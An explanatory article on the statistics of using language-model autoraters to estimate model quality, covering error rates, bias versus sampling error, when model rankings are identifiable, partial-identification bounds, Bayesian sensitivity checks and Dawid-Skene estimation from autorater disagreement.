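# Estimating a generative model's quality from autorater scores alone, and when the estimate is statistically valid

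## What is being estimated, and why raw autorater scores miss it

An autorater is an automated system, usually a large language model, that scores the outputs of other AI models in place of people. To estimate how good a new chatbot is, a developer can collect its answers to a few thousand prompts, have the autorater score each answer using instructions on what counts as good, and report the average. Much of the literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". Some developers train their autoraters further on human ratings, as *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024) notes, while others only write a prompt, which may include a few rated examples.

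The developer wants to know how people would rate the model. The autorater's average score is a substitute for people's ratings, and the question is when it is a valid estimate of them.

Autoraters are used in place of human raters mainly to save money and time. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) describes human annotation as difficult, expensive and slow, particularly where raters need specialist knowledge. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), experts spent an estimated 200 person-hours checking the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. That was for one task, and new models appear every few weeks. For clinical reasoning or mathematical proofs, the usual standard is a vote among several experts, which *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls prohibitively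 expensive in many cases. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) also lists subjectivity and variation between raters among the limits of human ratings.

Autoraters can also look about as reliable as the people they replace. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes one that grades data-analysis plans against a rubric. It agreed with human experts on 82.4% of items, and the experts agreed with each other on 82.2%. Figures like these are weaker evidence than they look for doing without new human labels, though they are commonly used to argue for it.

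### Two ways of scoring

In single-output scoring, the rater sees one output and gives it a grade, such as pass or fail, or a number from 0 to 10. In side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two models' outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that side-by-side human labels show only the differences in quality between models. If every model improved by the same amount, the comparison results would not change. A 55% win rate is therefore compatible with both models being excellent or both being poor. Jain and colleagues make a similar criticism of Elo ratings, which websites compute from side-by-side votes to rank models.

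Pass-or-fail scoring of single outputs is the simplest case to analyse. Fiedler (2026) observes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same algebra applies to win rates if "good" means "people prefer model A's output".

### From the true score to the raw score

Suppose people follow a stated protocol to mark each output good or bad. The true score, θ, is the share of the evaluated model's outputs they would mark good if they rated it on every prompt of interest. This definition takes the human label as the standard of correctness. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*: either the raters agree, or the protocol settles their disagreements. Where people systematically disagree about what is good, θ depends on the protocol as well as the model.

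The raw autorater score, p, is the share of outputs that the autorater passes. Two error rates connect it to θ, and both come from medical testing:

- sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good outputs that the autorater passes;
- specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects.

The outputs that pass come from two sources. A share θ of all outputs is good, and the autorater passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is bad, and the autorater wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives

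p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Collecting the terms in θ gives the same equation as a straight line:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1.

The slope J is Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect autorater and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. When J is 0, p is the same whatever the model's quality. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of an autorater that passes everything (q1 = 1 and q0 = 0), so every model scores 100%.

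Suppose an autorater passes 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones, the rates Lee and colleagues use in their illustration. If the evaluated model produces 1,000 responses and 500 are good, the autorater passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones. The developer sees 600 passes and reports a score of 0.6 for a model whose true score is 0.5.

Other true scores give other errors:

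| True score θ | Raw score p | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The error changes sign at 0.75 because two kinds of mistake pull against each other. False passes raise the score by (1 − θ)(1 − q0), and false rejections lower it by θ(1 − q1). A weak model produces many bad outputs, so false passes dominate. A strong model produces few, so false rejections do. The two balance where

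θ = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)],

which here is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. At that one true score the raw score happens to be right.

The crossover depends on the error rates, and on real tasks it can be very high. Jain and colleagues tested 14 language models as autoraters of programming feedback. Most of them passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Rates of exactly 96% and 25% give J = 0.21 and a crossover of about 0.95, so the raw score would overstate the quality of nearly every model. By human labels, GPT-4's feedback was valid 86.5% of the time and Claude Opus 3's 95.4%. At those autorater rates, their raw scores would be about 93% and 95%.

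That shrinkage follows directly from the straight line. If an autorater has the same error rates on two models (an assumption called constancy), the term 1 − q0 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and

Δp = J·Δθ.

In the running example, J = 0.6. Two models with true scores of 0.50 and 0.70 get raw scores of 0.60 and 0.72, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

The formula also explains why high agreement with people is weak evidence that an autorater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Agreement depends on both the autorater's error rates and the proportion of good outputs in the sample. About 7.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' data was invalid, so an autorater that passed everything would agree with the human label 92.5% of the time while providing no information. An autorater with the rates above would agree about 91% of the time. *Reliability without Validity*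 (2026) found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than a measure that discounts agreement by chance, for all 21 autoraters tested.

### Bias and sampling error

A raw score can be wrong for two unrelated reasons, sampling error and bias. Sampling error occurs because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different average. Bias is the gap between p and θ shown in the table. Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error but not bias. Vossler and colleagues describe the underlying uncertainties as aleatoric (chance variation in the scores) and epistemic (ignorance of how good the autorater is).

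The usual error bar covers sampling error only. For n outputs, the standard 95% interval around an observed score p is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the model with a true score of 0.5 comes out at exactly 0.6. The interval then shrinks as follows:

- with 100 prompts, it runs from 0.50 to 0.70, and its lower end lies just above the true score;
- with 1,000 prompts, from 0.57 to 0.63;
- with 10,000 prompts, from 0.59 to 0.61.

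If the 100-prompt test were repeated many times, its 95% intervals would contain the true score a little under half the time. With 1,000 prompts they would almost never contain it, because the larger test set narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong number.

Lee and colleagues simulated this experiment with the same error rates, 1,000 test outputs and 21 true scores between 0 and 1, repeating each setting 10,000 times. Intervals around the raw scores almost never contained the true score, except at a few of the 21 values, while intervals that corrected for the autorater's error rates contained it about 95% of the time at every value. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem on a benchmark of 4,961 real user prompts. In 50 runs, no 95% interval around the raw scores contained the reference value. The reference labels came from GPT-5,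 a stronger language model, not people, so the result is better evidence about the statistics than about human preference.

Sample-size rules don't correct for autorater bias. Rudd and colleagues recommend the formula n = z²·m(1 − m)/ε², where m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. By this formula, measuring a score near 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 outputs. That is correct for sampling error, but if the autorater adds 10 points of bias, the estimate will be off by twice that margin at any n.

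How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the bias, and a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. For the model with a true score of 0.5, the average of unlimited autorater scores has a typical error of 0.10, the same as 25 randomly chosen human labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) constructs a milder case with synthetic data, in which the true score is 0.733 and the autorater's average settles at 0.70. In this case, 100 human labels give a valid but wide interval, from about 0.65 to 0.82. The average of 5,000 autorater labels will usually be closer to the truth than the average of those 100 human labels, and matching it would take roughly 170 human labels. The interval around the autorater's average is still invalid, because it gives almost no probability to the true value. Someone who knew that the bias was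 only three points could accept it, but the size of the bias can't be determined from the autorater's scores alone.

Significance tests on raw scores can also mislead. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes in a style that the autorater passes more often. Their raw scores differ, and with enough prompts the difference becomes statistically significant, though people would see no difference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest where agreement between people and the autorater counted as "almost perfect". Arawjo also cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

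### Three claims a score can support

People use evaluation scores to say which of two models is better, by how much, or how good one model is in absolute terms. Each of these claims requires knowing more about the autorater than the one before it.

Estimating the **order** of two models requires the weakest assumptions. If the autorater's error rates are the same on both models, even if unknown, and J is above zero, the raw score increases with true quality, so the better model gets the higher raw score given enough prompts.

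**The gap** needs the value of J as well. Dividing the observed 12 points by 0.6 recovers the true 20.

Estimating **the level** requires q1 and q0 separately, because recovering θ from p means inverting the whole line. A release threshold, such as "ship if at least 70% of answers are acceptable", also depends on the level. Landesberg and Narayan make a similar distinction between ranking and level claims. A ranking stays correct under any distortion that keeps the models in order, while a level is correct only if the remaining errors average to zero on that particular model.

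This order of difficulty assumes constancy, and without it even the easiest claim can fail. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice exam questions. The autorater saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option, and the exam's answer key supplied the true labels in place of human raters. The results with Mistral Large as autorater were:

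| Subject | Model | True score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemma 3 | 0.334 | 0.723 |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 | 0.308 | 0.698 |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 0.766 | 0.699 |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 0.718 | 0.826 |

In law, both models' raw scores are off by 39 points, yet the raw gap of 2.5 points nearly matches the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck. J was below 0.2 for both models, so the raw gap would have been half a point or less if the autorater's error rates had been the same for both. In biology, the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. A developer who saw only the raw scores could not tell that the gap was nearly right in law and the order was wrong in biology.

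### Three states of knowledge

What a developer can claim also depends on which human labels already exist.

With **no human labels**, nobody has measured q1 or q0 on the task. A raw score of 0.6 could then mean a true score of 0.6 if the autorater is perfect, 0.5 if q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7, or 0.67 if both are 0.8. Vossler and colleagues study what can still be inferred about the true score in this case.

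With **labels on other models only**, the developer can measure the autorater's error rates on those models and apply them to the new one. Jain and colleagues consider this the common situation, since a team that has evaluated models before will often have human labels for a few older ones. In their own study, Jain and colleagues had such labels for six of 14 models. Maia Polo and colleagues work in the same setting when they predict the average ratings of models whose human labels they have held back. The new model needs no human labels, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how the older labels apply to it.

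With **labels on this model**, the developer can measure the autorater's errors on the model's own outputs, as Hofer and colleagues do when they combine a small human-rated sample with a large autorater-rated one. The developer then doesn't have to rely on error rates measured on other models. But people still have to do some of the labeling that the autorater was meant to replace. Full annotation took about 40 person-hours per model in Jain and colleagues' study.

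## What autorater scores show when there are no human labels at all

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. Without human labels, a developer can estimate the raw score p to any precision by scoring enough outputs, but the true score θ is identifiable only if a single value of θ could have produced that p. A raw score of 0.6 is consistent with true scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, depending on the autorater's error rates, and scoring another million outputs would not show which is correct.

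The order of several models can be identifiable even when their true scores are not. Vossler and colleagues study when this holds for autoraters with unmeasured error rates. It depends mainly on whether the error rates differ between the evaluated models and on how many levels the scoring scale has.

### Ranking with two score levels

Constancy requires the autorater to have the same error rates on every evaluated model, but the rates may be high, and the developer need not know them. A weaker version of the assumption lets the error rates differ only on the autorater's own outputs, where its scoring may be more lenient or stricter. Without constancy, every evaluated model has its own q1 and q0.

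If full constancy holds and the autorater does better than chance (J above zero), one autorater is enough to rank any number of models on a pass-or-fail scale, because the raw score p = (1 − q0) + J·θ rises in a straight line with the true score θ. A model with only bad outputs would get a raw score of 1 − q0, and a model with only good outputs would get q1. A model's true score is its relative position between those two ends. Other error rates that meet the same conditions would move the ends and change the distances between the models' raw scores, but not the models' order.

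The better-than-chance condition matters because scores alone can't confirm it. Suppose two models get raw scores of 0.72 and 0.60. If the autorater has q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, their true scores are 0.70 and 0.50. If it has q1 = 0.3 and q0 = 0.1, it passes bad outputs more often than good ones, and the same raw scores correspond to true scores of 0.30 and 0.50, so the model with the higher raw score is actually worse. Few people would take this second case seriously for a capable language model on a familiar task, but it is harder to dismiss where polished wrong answers look better than plain correct ones.

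Even when the order is identifiable in principle, a weak autorater also needs many more outputs to reveal it. It multiplies true gaps by J, so the number of outputs needed to detect a gap grows roughly with 1/J². At J = 0.21, which is typical of the programming-feedback autoraters described earlier, it needs about 23 times as many outputs as a perfect autorater would.

Many evaluations include the autorater itself, or an earlier version of it, among the models they rank. If the autorater may treat itself differently, its score for its own outputs is useless for comparison. Vossler and colleagues show that the ranking is still identifiable with two autoraters and four models. To see why it takes four, let X and Y be language models that serve as autoraters and also take part in the evaluation, alongside two other models, V and W. Leaving out the scores they give themselves, suppose the pass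 rates are as follows:

| Evaluated model | Scored by X | Scored by Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.70 | – |
| V | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| W | 0.50 | 0.40 |

X and Y each rank the other three models correctly, so both are better than V, and V is better than W. Comparing X's score of 0.75 with Y's 0.70 doesn't settle which of those two is better, because the scores come from autoraters with different error rates. But X and Y both scored V and W, so the true gap between V and W can serve as a common unit. In X's scores, Y is ahead of V by 0.10, which equals the V–W gap. In Y's scores, X is ahead of V by 0.15 and the V–W gap is 0.20, so X is ahead by only three quarters of a gap. Y is therefore the better model, although X received the higher raw score.

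Without W there would be no common unit, and we could tell from the scores only that both X and Y beat V. The method also fails if V and W are equally good, and it becomes very imprecise if they are nearly equal.

The benchmark *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models follow several instructions given over a conversation. For part of the test, autoraters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response kept to a required tone. Replacing one autorater with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of the models nearly unchanged, as we would expect under constancy on a two-level scale. The paper advises readers to rely on the ranking more than on the scores.

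The ranking could be stable and still wrong, since the three autoraters could share a preference that people don't have. Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on this part of the test, was also one of the autoraters, and the test contained only tasks that it had solved at least once in up to eight attempts. Another autorater, GPT-5.5, was not among the 14 models, so it was not grading its own work.

### How much variation in error rates reverses an order

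When an autorater's error rates differ between models, it may rank them in the wrong order, even on a two-level scale. Suppose model A has a true score of 0.55, and the autorater has its usual error rates on A, accepting 90% of good answers and rejecting 70% of bad ones. A's raw score is 0.63. Model B has a true score of 0.50, but its bad answers are more persuasive. The autorater still accepts 90% of B's good answers but rejects only 60% of its bad ones. B's raw score is 0.65, so the worse model scores higher.

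*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the exact condition under which two models' order reverses in scores that a developer has corrected with one shared pair of error rates. The same condition applies to raw scores, whose order reverses when the worse model's error minus the better model's error is greater than the true gap. Here the errors are +0.15 for B, the worse model, and +0.08 for A, so the difference of 0.07 exceeds the true gap of 0.05.

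In this example, a difference in specificity of more than 6 points is enough to reverse the order. If A's true score were 0.70 instead of 0.55, the difference would have to exceed 24 points. Models whose true scores are far apart can therefore stay in the right order even when their error rates differ by enough to misorder models with similar true scores. But the developer sees only raw scores, and a large gap between those may itself come from a difference in error rates. This happened with real autoraters in Fiedler's biology comparison, where raw scores put two models in the wrong order.

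### Ranking with three or more levels

Many autoraters use scales with more than two levels, such as poor, acceptable and good, or 1 to 10. On these scales, the models' order is in general not identifiable, even if the autorater has the same error rates on every model and does much better than chance. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, calls the change between two and three levels a "phase transition".

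Suppose an autorater scores outputs 1, 2 or 3. It gives these scores to 30%, 40% and 30% of model A's outputs, and to 35%, 28% and 37% of model B's, so A averages 2.00 and B averages 2.02. Suppose also that its only mistake is to give a 1 to a fraction m of the outputs that deserve a 2. The observed share of 2s is then (1 − m) times the true share, so dividing it by 1 − m recovers the true share. The true share of 1s is the observed share minus the increase in 2s.

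| | Low (1) | Middling (2) | High (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as scored | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| B, as scored | 35.0% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 2.02 |
| A, true shares if m = 5% | 27.9% | 42.1% | 30.0% | 2.02 |
| B, true shares if m = 5% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 37.0% | 2.03 |
| A, true shares if m = 30% | 12.9% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 2.17 |
| B, true shares if m = 30% | 23.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 2.14 |

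B is better if the autorater marks down 5% of middling outputs, and A is better if it marks down 30%. The models are equally good at about 14% (one in seven). The 5% and 30% autoraters are both fairly accurate, treat the two models alike, and would produce exactly the same scores on unlimited outputs, so the scores can't show which autorater is in use.

The order changes because A has more 2s than B, so a higher m raises A's corrected average more. For each observed 2, another m/(1 − m) middling outputs are hidden among the 1s. Counting each observed 2 as 2 + m/(1 − m) points therefore gives the true average. That is 2.05 points when m is 5% and 2.43 when m is 30%. The developer needs to know m to compare a model with many 2s to a model with more 1s and more 3s.

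Vossler and colleagues explain the result with geometry. A probability simplex is the set of all ways to divide 100% among several levels. It is a line segment for two levels and a triangle for three. With three levels, each evaluated model is a point in the triangle, given by the shares of 1s, 2s and 3s that the autorater assigns to its outputs. Three more points give the shares that the autorater assigns to outputs whose true quality is low, middling or high. These three points are the corners of a smaller triangle that contains all the models.

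Lines from a model's point to the three corners divide the small triangle into three pieces. The area of the piece opposite a corner, as a fraction of the whole triangle's area, is the share of the model's outputs that truly belong at that corner's level. When someone moves a corner by assuming different error rates, the pieces change size by different amounts for different models. Moving a corner can put one model past another, which moving the ends of a line segment can't do.

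The scores do rule out some possibilities. In the example, m can't exceed three sevenths (about 43%), because a higher value would make model A's share of truly low outputs negative. Some comparisons also come out the same for any value of m. If one model received fewer 1s and more 3s than another, it would come out ahead whether the autorater marked middling outputs down or up, as long as neither mistake affected more than half of them. A and B are hard to compare because B received more 1s and more 3s than A.

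Merging levels after the fact is only a partial solution. A developer could count 3s as passes and everything else as failures, which makes B the better model, with 37% against 30%. That conclusion is sound in this example because the autorater never mistakes a lower output for a 3, but it is about the share of high-quality outputs, not average quality. If the autorater sometimes gave 3s to middling outputs but never to low ones, its specificity on the merged scale would depend on how many of a model's failures were middling. Specificity could then differ between models even if the autorater's error rates on the three-level scale were the same for both.

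The theorem gives some support to the common advice to ask autoraters for pass or fail instead of a grade. The advice works if people's judgments also have two levels. If people see degrees of quality, pass-or-fail ratings miss the differences among outputs that pass and among those that fail.

### What the scores show about a model's level

On a two-level scale with constancy, the order is identifiable but the true scores aren't. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that, unless something rules out J = 0, a raw score such as 0.6 fits any true score from 0 to 1. Assuming that good outputs pass at least as often as bad ones doesn't help, because an autorater that passes 60% of each satisfies that assumption.

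The same paper proves that if a method computes an interval for θ from autorater scores, and the interval must have 95% coverage whatever the autorater's error rates are, then the method has to report the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any sample size. Reporting narrower intervals more often, with the same coverage, requires an assumption about the autorater.

One way forward is to assume ranges for the error rates and report every true score that is consistent with them. Economists call this partial identification. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, describes it as finding bounds from imperfect data and weak but credible assumptions, and used it early in the COVID-19 pandemic to bound how many people had the virus when nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were. For known error rates, solving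 the straight line for θ gives the formula that epidemiologists use for the share of infected people:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

Suppose a developer is willing to assume only that q1 is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q0 between 0.6 and 0.8. For p = 0.6, θ falls as q1 rises and rises as q0 rises, so the extremes are at opposite corners of the assumed ranges:

- the lowest value is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2/0.55, or 0.36;
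- the highest value is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4/0.65, or 0.62.

These are the narrowest bounds that the assumptions allow. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) establishes the corresponding result for medical tests whose error rates researchers can only partly determine. If the developer also allows for sampling error in p, scoring more outputs soon stops helping:

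| Outputs scored | 95% interval for p | Range for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.62 |

The width never falls below 25 points. The only way to narrow it further is to learn more about the autorater.

A developer may be more comfortable assuming only minimum values for q1 and q0 than full ranges. Chen and colleagues show that if q1 is at least a and q0 is at least b, θ lies between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a, cut off at 0 and 1. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.6, the bounds in the running example are 0.33 and 0.71. They are wider than the bounds from full ranges because q1 or q0 can now equal 1, which means the autorater never makes one of the two kinds of mistake.

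Chen and colleagues apply these formulas to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65.0% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses as toxic. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and correctly cleared 87.1% of the others. If those two rates are treated as minimums, the toxic share lies between 49.7% and 70.7%. Treating them as exact gives 65.0%, which matches the experts' figure because the rates were calculated from the same responses. Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic responses, and its bounds ran from 15.6% to 78.9%. The rates came from the experts' labels, so the example shows how useful good assumptions about them would be, but doesn't show how to get those assumptions without labels.

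Asking the same autorater several times can narrow the bounds if the developer keeps the full pattern of answers. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, an autorater answered five times about each item, and the true share was 0.65. If the autorater's average accuracy was assumed to be at least 70% on each class, the average answer alone gave bounds of 0.38 to 0.81, while the distribution of the five-answer counts gave 0.48 to 0.78. This improvement didn't depend on assuming that repeated answers err independently, but without the accuracy assumption the bounds would again have been 0 to 1.

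Other models' scores can also narrow the estimate if constancy holds. When the autorater does better than chance, every model's raw score must lie between 1 − q0 and q1, so the highest and lowest scores on a leaderboard limit the possible error rates. Suppose the raw scores run from 0.30 to 0.84. Then q1 is at least 0.84, 1 − q0 is at most 0.30, and the model with a raw score of 0.6 has a true score between 0.43 and 0.71. This method needs no human labels and no guess about the autorater's accuracy beyond its being better than chance. But it relies on constancy across models of very different quality, where the assumption is least plausible.

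### From bounds to rankings

Autorater scores can show which of two models is better even when the bounds on their true scores overlap. With the ranges assumed above, a model with a raw score of 0.6 has a true score between 0.36 and 0.62, and a model with a raw score of 0.7 has one between 0.55 and 0.77. These intervals overlap, so comparing them doesn't settle the order. But if both models share the same unknown error rates, the second is certainly better, and its lead is 0.1/J. Since J is between 0.45 and 0.75, the lead is between 13 and 22 percentage points.

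If error rates can differ between models within the ranges, the overlap does matter, and either of the two models could be better. Ameur and colleagues turn such intervals into ranges of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest possible score exceeds its highest. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it certainly beats. If a third model has a raw score of 0.85, its true score is at least 0.82, so it ranks first, and the other two rank second and third in an unknown order.

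Ranking models by the midpoints of their score intervals is unreliable, because nothing makes the true score more likely to be near the midpoint than near the ends. Ameur and colleagues simulated intervals that contained the true scores but whose midpoints were alternately 0.025 too high and 0.025 too low. The ranges of possible ranks from these intervals contained all the true ranks in each of 1,000 runs, while ranking by midpoint never recovered the full order.

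### Varying the assumptions

Worst-case bounds treat all permitted error rates alike, but a developer will usually find some far more plausible than others. A Bayesian analysis expresses those beliefs as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and combines it with the scores to give a probability for each possible ranking. However, when the scores don't identify the correct ranking, the prior determines the answer.

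When autoraters compare answers side by side, they often prefer longer or more elaborate ones. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model that separates each answer's quality score from the bonus the autorater gives to elaborate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't separate the two. Raising the quality score of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves the predicted result of every comparison unchanged. Across 48 sets of real autorater verdicts, every size of bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this.

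The usual software still reports a single "debiased" ranking, because its prior assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In an experiment where this was true by construction, the correction helped five inexpensive autoraters find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. The benefit shrank when better answers also tended to be more elaborate. The correction made the ranking worse once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

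The same paper offers a remedy that requires no human labels. The autorater judges the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so any difference in its verdicts must come from the presentation. This makes the bonus for elaborate presentation identifiable. The method assumes that people would rate the two versions equally, which is reasonable if the elaboration is padding but not if it is an explanation that helps the reader.

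To check how much the prior affects a ranking of models, Vossler and colleagues repeat the ranking under priors that express different beliefs about the autorater's quality. They place these priors on the positions of the autorater's corners in the simplex, which amounts to placing them on its error rates. If two models keep the same order under all of these priors, their order doesn't depend on which of those beliefs is correct. Otherwise, the scores alone can't support the order, however confident the result looks under any single prior.

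In the three-level example, suppose that all values of m from zero up to some maximum remain equally likely after the developer has seen the scores. If the maximum is 10%, model B is certainly better. At 20%, the probability that B is better is 71%. At 30%, the models are nearly even, with a 52% probability that A is better, and at 40% that probability rises to 64%. A developer who tried only the first prior would report a clear win for B. Trying all four shows that the result depends on how often the autorater marks middling outputs down, which the developer would need human labels to determine.

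In this kind of analysis, the value of a stable ranking depends on the range of priors. If they all assume constancy and constancy is false, the ranking can be stable and wrong. Adding a second autorater gives a limited check. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that enough disagreement between two autoraters proves that at least one falls below a required accuracy, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

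Vossler and colleagues tested their method on five benchmarks. They found that rankings from autoraters alone were robust on many datasets but not all, and that intervals that included uncertainty about the autorater had much better coverage than those from existing methods. They compared their method with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the scored outputs and recomputes the result. The bootstrap measures how much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts, but it treats the autorater's scores as correct.

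On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, coverage was 0.89 for the Bayesian intervals and 0.56 for the bootstrap. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, it was 0.74 and 0.37. The Bayesian intervals still fell short of the usual target of 0.95. Their coverage depends on whether the priors give enough weight to the errors the autoraters make, and on Omni-MATH the priors evidently didn't.

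Omni-MATH was also where the rankings changed with the prior. This happens when the models' scores are closer together than the shifts that plausible error rates could cause. Those shifts are probably large for Olympiad problems, because an autorater that can't reliably solve a problem has little basis for marking someone else's solution, which makes a wide range of error rates plausible. The autorater may also pass wrong answers from a fluent model more often than those from a clumsy one. The error rates would then differ between models, and even two-level scores might rank them in the wrong order.

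## Inferring error rates from disagreement among several autoraters

When several autoraters score the same responses, the developer learns how often each one passes a response and which responses they agree on. Vossler and colleagues' limits on ranking hold for any number of autoraters, but the proof uses only each autorater's score distribution. Agreement on individual responses adds information that, under strong assumptions about how autoraters err, determines their error rates and the true score without any human labels.

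Statisticians call this latent-class estimation. It treats the human label of each response as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Much of the theory comes from medicine, where a definitive diagnosis is often unavailable. Walter and Irwig note that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

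### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose autoraters A, B and C score the same 1,000 responses from the model whose true score is 0.5. A and B have the error rates used so far (q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7), while C is weaker, with q1 = 0.8 and q0 = 0.6. Each passes 600 responses, so all three give the same raw score of 0.6. A majority vote passes 606, slightly further from the true 500.

The joint verdicts do separate them. If A's and B's verdicts were unrelated, 360 responses (0.6 × 0.6 of the total) would pass both. Instead, 450 do, an excess of 9 percentage points. For A and C, 420 responses pass both, an excess of 6 points.

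The main assumption is conditional independence. Among good responses, and separately among bad ones, a mistake by one autorater must not change the chance that another makes a mistake. Any excess agreement then comes from the quality of the responses, and for A and B it equals

θ(1 − θ)·J_A·J_B,

where J_A and J_B are their Youden's indices. C's excess agreement with A is two thirds of B's, so C's index is two thirds of B's.

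We can find the true score, θ, from the three-way pattern of verdicts. We count a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0, subtract each autorater's pass rate from its verdict, multiply the three differences, and average the products over all responses. Under conditional independence, this average equals θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)·J_A·J_B·J_C. In this example the average is zero, so θ must be 0.5. The excess of 0.09 then gives J = 0.6 for A and B, and C's index is 0.4.

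### The Dawid-Skene procedure

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard way of fitting this kind of model. They wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. With autoraters, the procedure works as follows:

1. Give each response a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
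2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate the share of good responses and each autorater's q1 and q0.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each response is good, given the verdicts on it.
4. Repeat step 2, counting a response with a probability of 0.89 as 0.89 of a good response and 0.11 of a bad one. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example, the majority vote labels 606 responses good. Measured against those labels, A and B each have q1 = 0.871 and q0 = 0.817, and C has q1 = 0.822 and q0 = 0.741. The probability that a response is good, A and B pass it, and C rejects it is 0.606 × 0.871 × 0.871 × 0.178 = 0.082. The probability that a response is bad and gets the same verdicts is 0.394 × 0.183 × 0.183 × 0.741 = 0.0098. A response with these verdicts is therefore good with probability 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.0098) = 0.89.

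| Verdicts | Responses | Probability good, first pass | Probability good, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 342 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| A and B pass, C rejects | 108 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| C and one of A or B pass | 156 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Only A or only B passes | 144 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Only C passes | 102 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| All three reject | 148 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first-pass probabilities add up to 602 good responses, so the estimated true score has moved only from 0.606 to 0.602. Dawid and Skene's abstract describes the algorithm as "slow but sure", and this example takes on the order of a hundred passes to settle at a score of 0.5 and the correct error rates for all three autoraters. By then, the estimates make a response in the third row of the table slightly more likely to be bad than good, even though two of the three autoraters pass it.

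Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate is much less precise than one would expect from the number of responses. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% margin of error for θ of about 10 points either way in this example. About 90 human labels would give the same precision.

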